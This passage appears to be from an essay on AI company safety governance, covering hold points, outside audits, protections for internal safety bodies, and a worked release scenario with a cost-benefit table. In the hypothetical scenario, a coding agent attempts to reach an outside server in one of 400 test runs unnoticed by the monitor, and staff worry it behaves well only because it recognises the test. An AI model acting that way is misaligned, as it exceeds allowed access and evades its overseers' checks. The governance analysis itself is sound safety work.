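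Belief in AI risk makes capability tests much better, but it isn't evidence of what a particular model can do. Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to require new evidence for each more capable generation. They also recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Worried staff would probably be good at this, because they have already spent a lot of time imagining failures.

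Hold points, tests and audits can all become box-ticking, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Barkett and colleagues warn that a company can complete every required safety process and still drift towards disaster, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. If testers learn which answers get a model through a hold point, they may keep going through the process after they have stopped looking for danger. This is a strong argument for having staff who care about the purpose of a control. But a hold point that has become a formality is a reason to require better evidence, since removing it would also remove the obligation to wait.

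Barkett and colleagues also favour a duty to answer safety objections in writing, and would have companies send them up through managers who are not under pressure to release.

An outside audit is the hardest control for belief to replace, because it serves people who can't see the staff's beliefs and may not share them. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding from outside the company, access that doesn't depend on its cooperation, and the power to publish. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Embedded evaluators at AI companies don't yet have that independence. A long record of clean audits might justify less frequent ones, but the reason would be the evidence from those audits rather than the staff's beliefs.

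### Protecting an internal safety body

Someone who can stop a release is not independent if the chief executive can dismiss them for doing so. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) suggested borrowing protections from US government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Caputo wrote that the Fed's leaders served staggered 14-year terms and that the president could remove them only for cause. The Fed also paid its costs from interest on securities instead of asking Congress for money. These protections made it harder for a president to demand a short economic boom before an election.

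Caputo found that in 2024, OpenAI's framework protected neither its Preparedness Team nor its Safety Advisory Group from removal. The team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the group, which decided whether to refer cases to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended for information on people he had chosen.

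Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to both bodies and that their members have protection against removal. He also wanted the company to set aside money for them that didn't depend on its growth, so that members could oppose a profitable release without risking their jobs. Naval Reactors gives its director similar security through an eight-year term.

One objection to a protected safety body is that it would slow the company down. Caputo accepts that it could reduce what American lawyers call "energy in the executive", a leader's ability to act decisively, and could use resources that might otherwise go towards AI's benefits. He considers these the tradeoffs of regulation. A company could limit these effects by giving the body only a narrow power, such as holding one model until it passes a specified test.

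Courts have also become more hostile to independent agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency at will. The concern is that voters can't hold officials accountable if the president can't control them. This concern matters little inside a company, since the public didn't elect the chief executive either. But a protected body could still be stubborn or wrong, and someone would need the power to correct it. The board could be allowed to lift a hold, provided that it published its reasons and nobody responsible for the release voted.

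More seriously, the company can usually remove the protection. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo discusses, doubts that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive. Caputo concedes that institutions may not be enough and that AI companies would still need outside regulation. Protections in a company's charter or in members' employment contracts would be harder to withdraw than those in a policy, though a determined board might still manage to withdraw them.

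Job security frees the members of a protected body to object, but it doesn't make them think differently from their colleagues. If a company filled the body with the same kind of researchers who build its models, they might share the mistake they were supposed to catch. At least some members should come from outside the company and the community it usually recruits from.

### One release, step by step

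Suppose a company is ten days from releasing an AI agent that writes and runs code. An engineer who is worried about such agents reads the test logs one evening and finds that the agent tried to reach an outside server in one of 400 runs.

No work rule required her to read the logs, and her team doesn't need one to decide how to investigate. The automated monitor missed the attempt, so the team improves the monitor and keeps running it on every test, including the thousands whose logs she will never read.

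The team then changes the agent's training and sees no further attempts in 400 new runs. This is weak evidence that the change worked, because an agent that still made one attempt per 400 runs on average would have a 37% chance of making none. The company's written test requires 3,000 clean runs, which would rule out a rate above about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Because the test is a hold point, the engineer doesn't have to persuade anyone to wait for it.

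The head of product suggests releasing the agent while the runs continue. The safety lead refuses, which she can do because she doesn't report to him. The company pays her in cash, so a delay doesn't reduce her pay. Another engineer objects that the agent may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Someone outside the product team has to answer the objection in writing, and admits that the company's own tests can't settle the question because they all share the same design. The company therefore asks an outside reviewer to build a test with a different design.

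The review will take five days and cost $25 million in lost sales. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would do $10 billion of harm. Suppose also that the reviewer would miss the flaw 20% of the time, for reasons unrelated to why the staff might miss it. The value of the review then depends on the company's two internal checks, which are the team's tests and the safety lead's assessment.

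| Internal checks | Chance of releasing a flawed agent without the review | With the review | Harm the review prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of flaws, for unrelated reasons | 0.10% | 0.02% | $8 million |
| Each misses 10%, half from a shared cause | 0.53% | 0.11% | $42 million |
| Each misses 5%, half from a shared cause | 0.26% | 0.05% | $20.5 million |

The review is worth doing only in the second case. In the third, stronger belief has made staff twice as careful, so the company could reasonably skip the review. This case is the most persuasive one for the substitution claim, which may sometimes be right for harms of this size.

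But $10 billion is the cost of a very bad security incident, and the staff fear something far worse. If a flawed release would do $1 trillion of harm, the review would prevent, on average, $800 million of harm in the first case and about $2 billion in the third. Belief may make staff less likely to miss a flaw, but if they are right about the risk, each flaw they miss could do far more damage. A company that cites its staff's fear of extinction as a reason to skip the review should also take that fear into account when it estimates the cost of a mistake.
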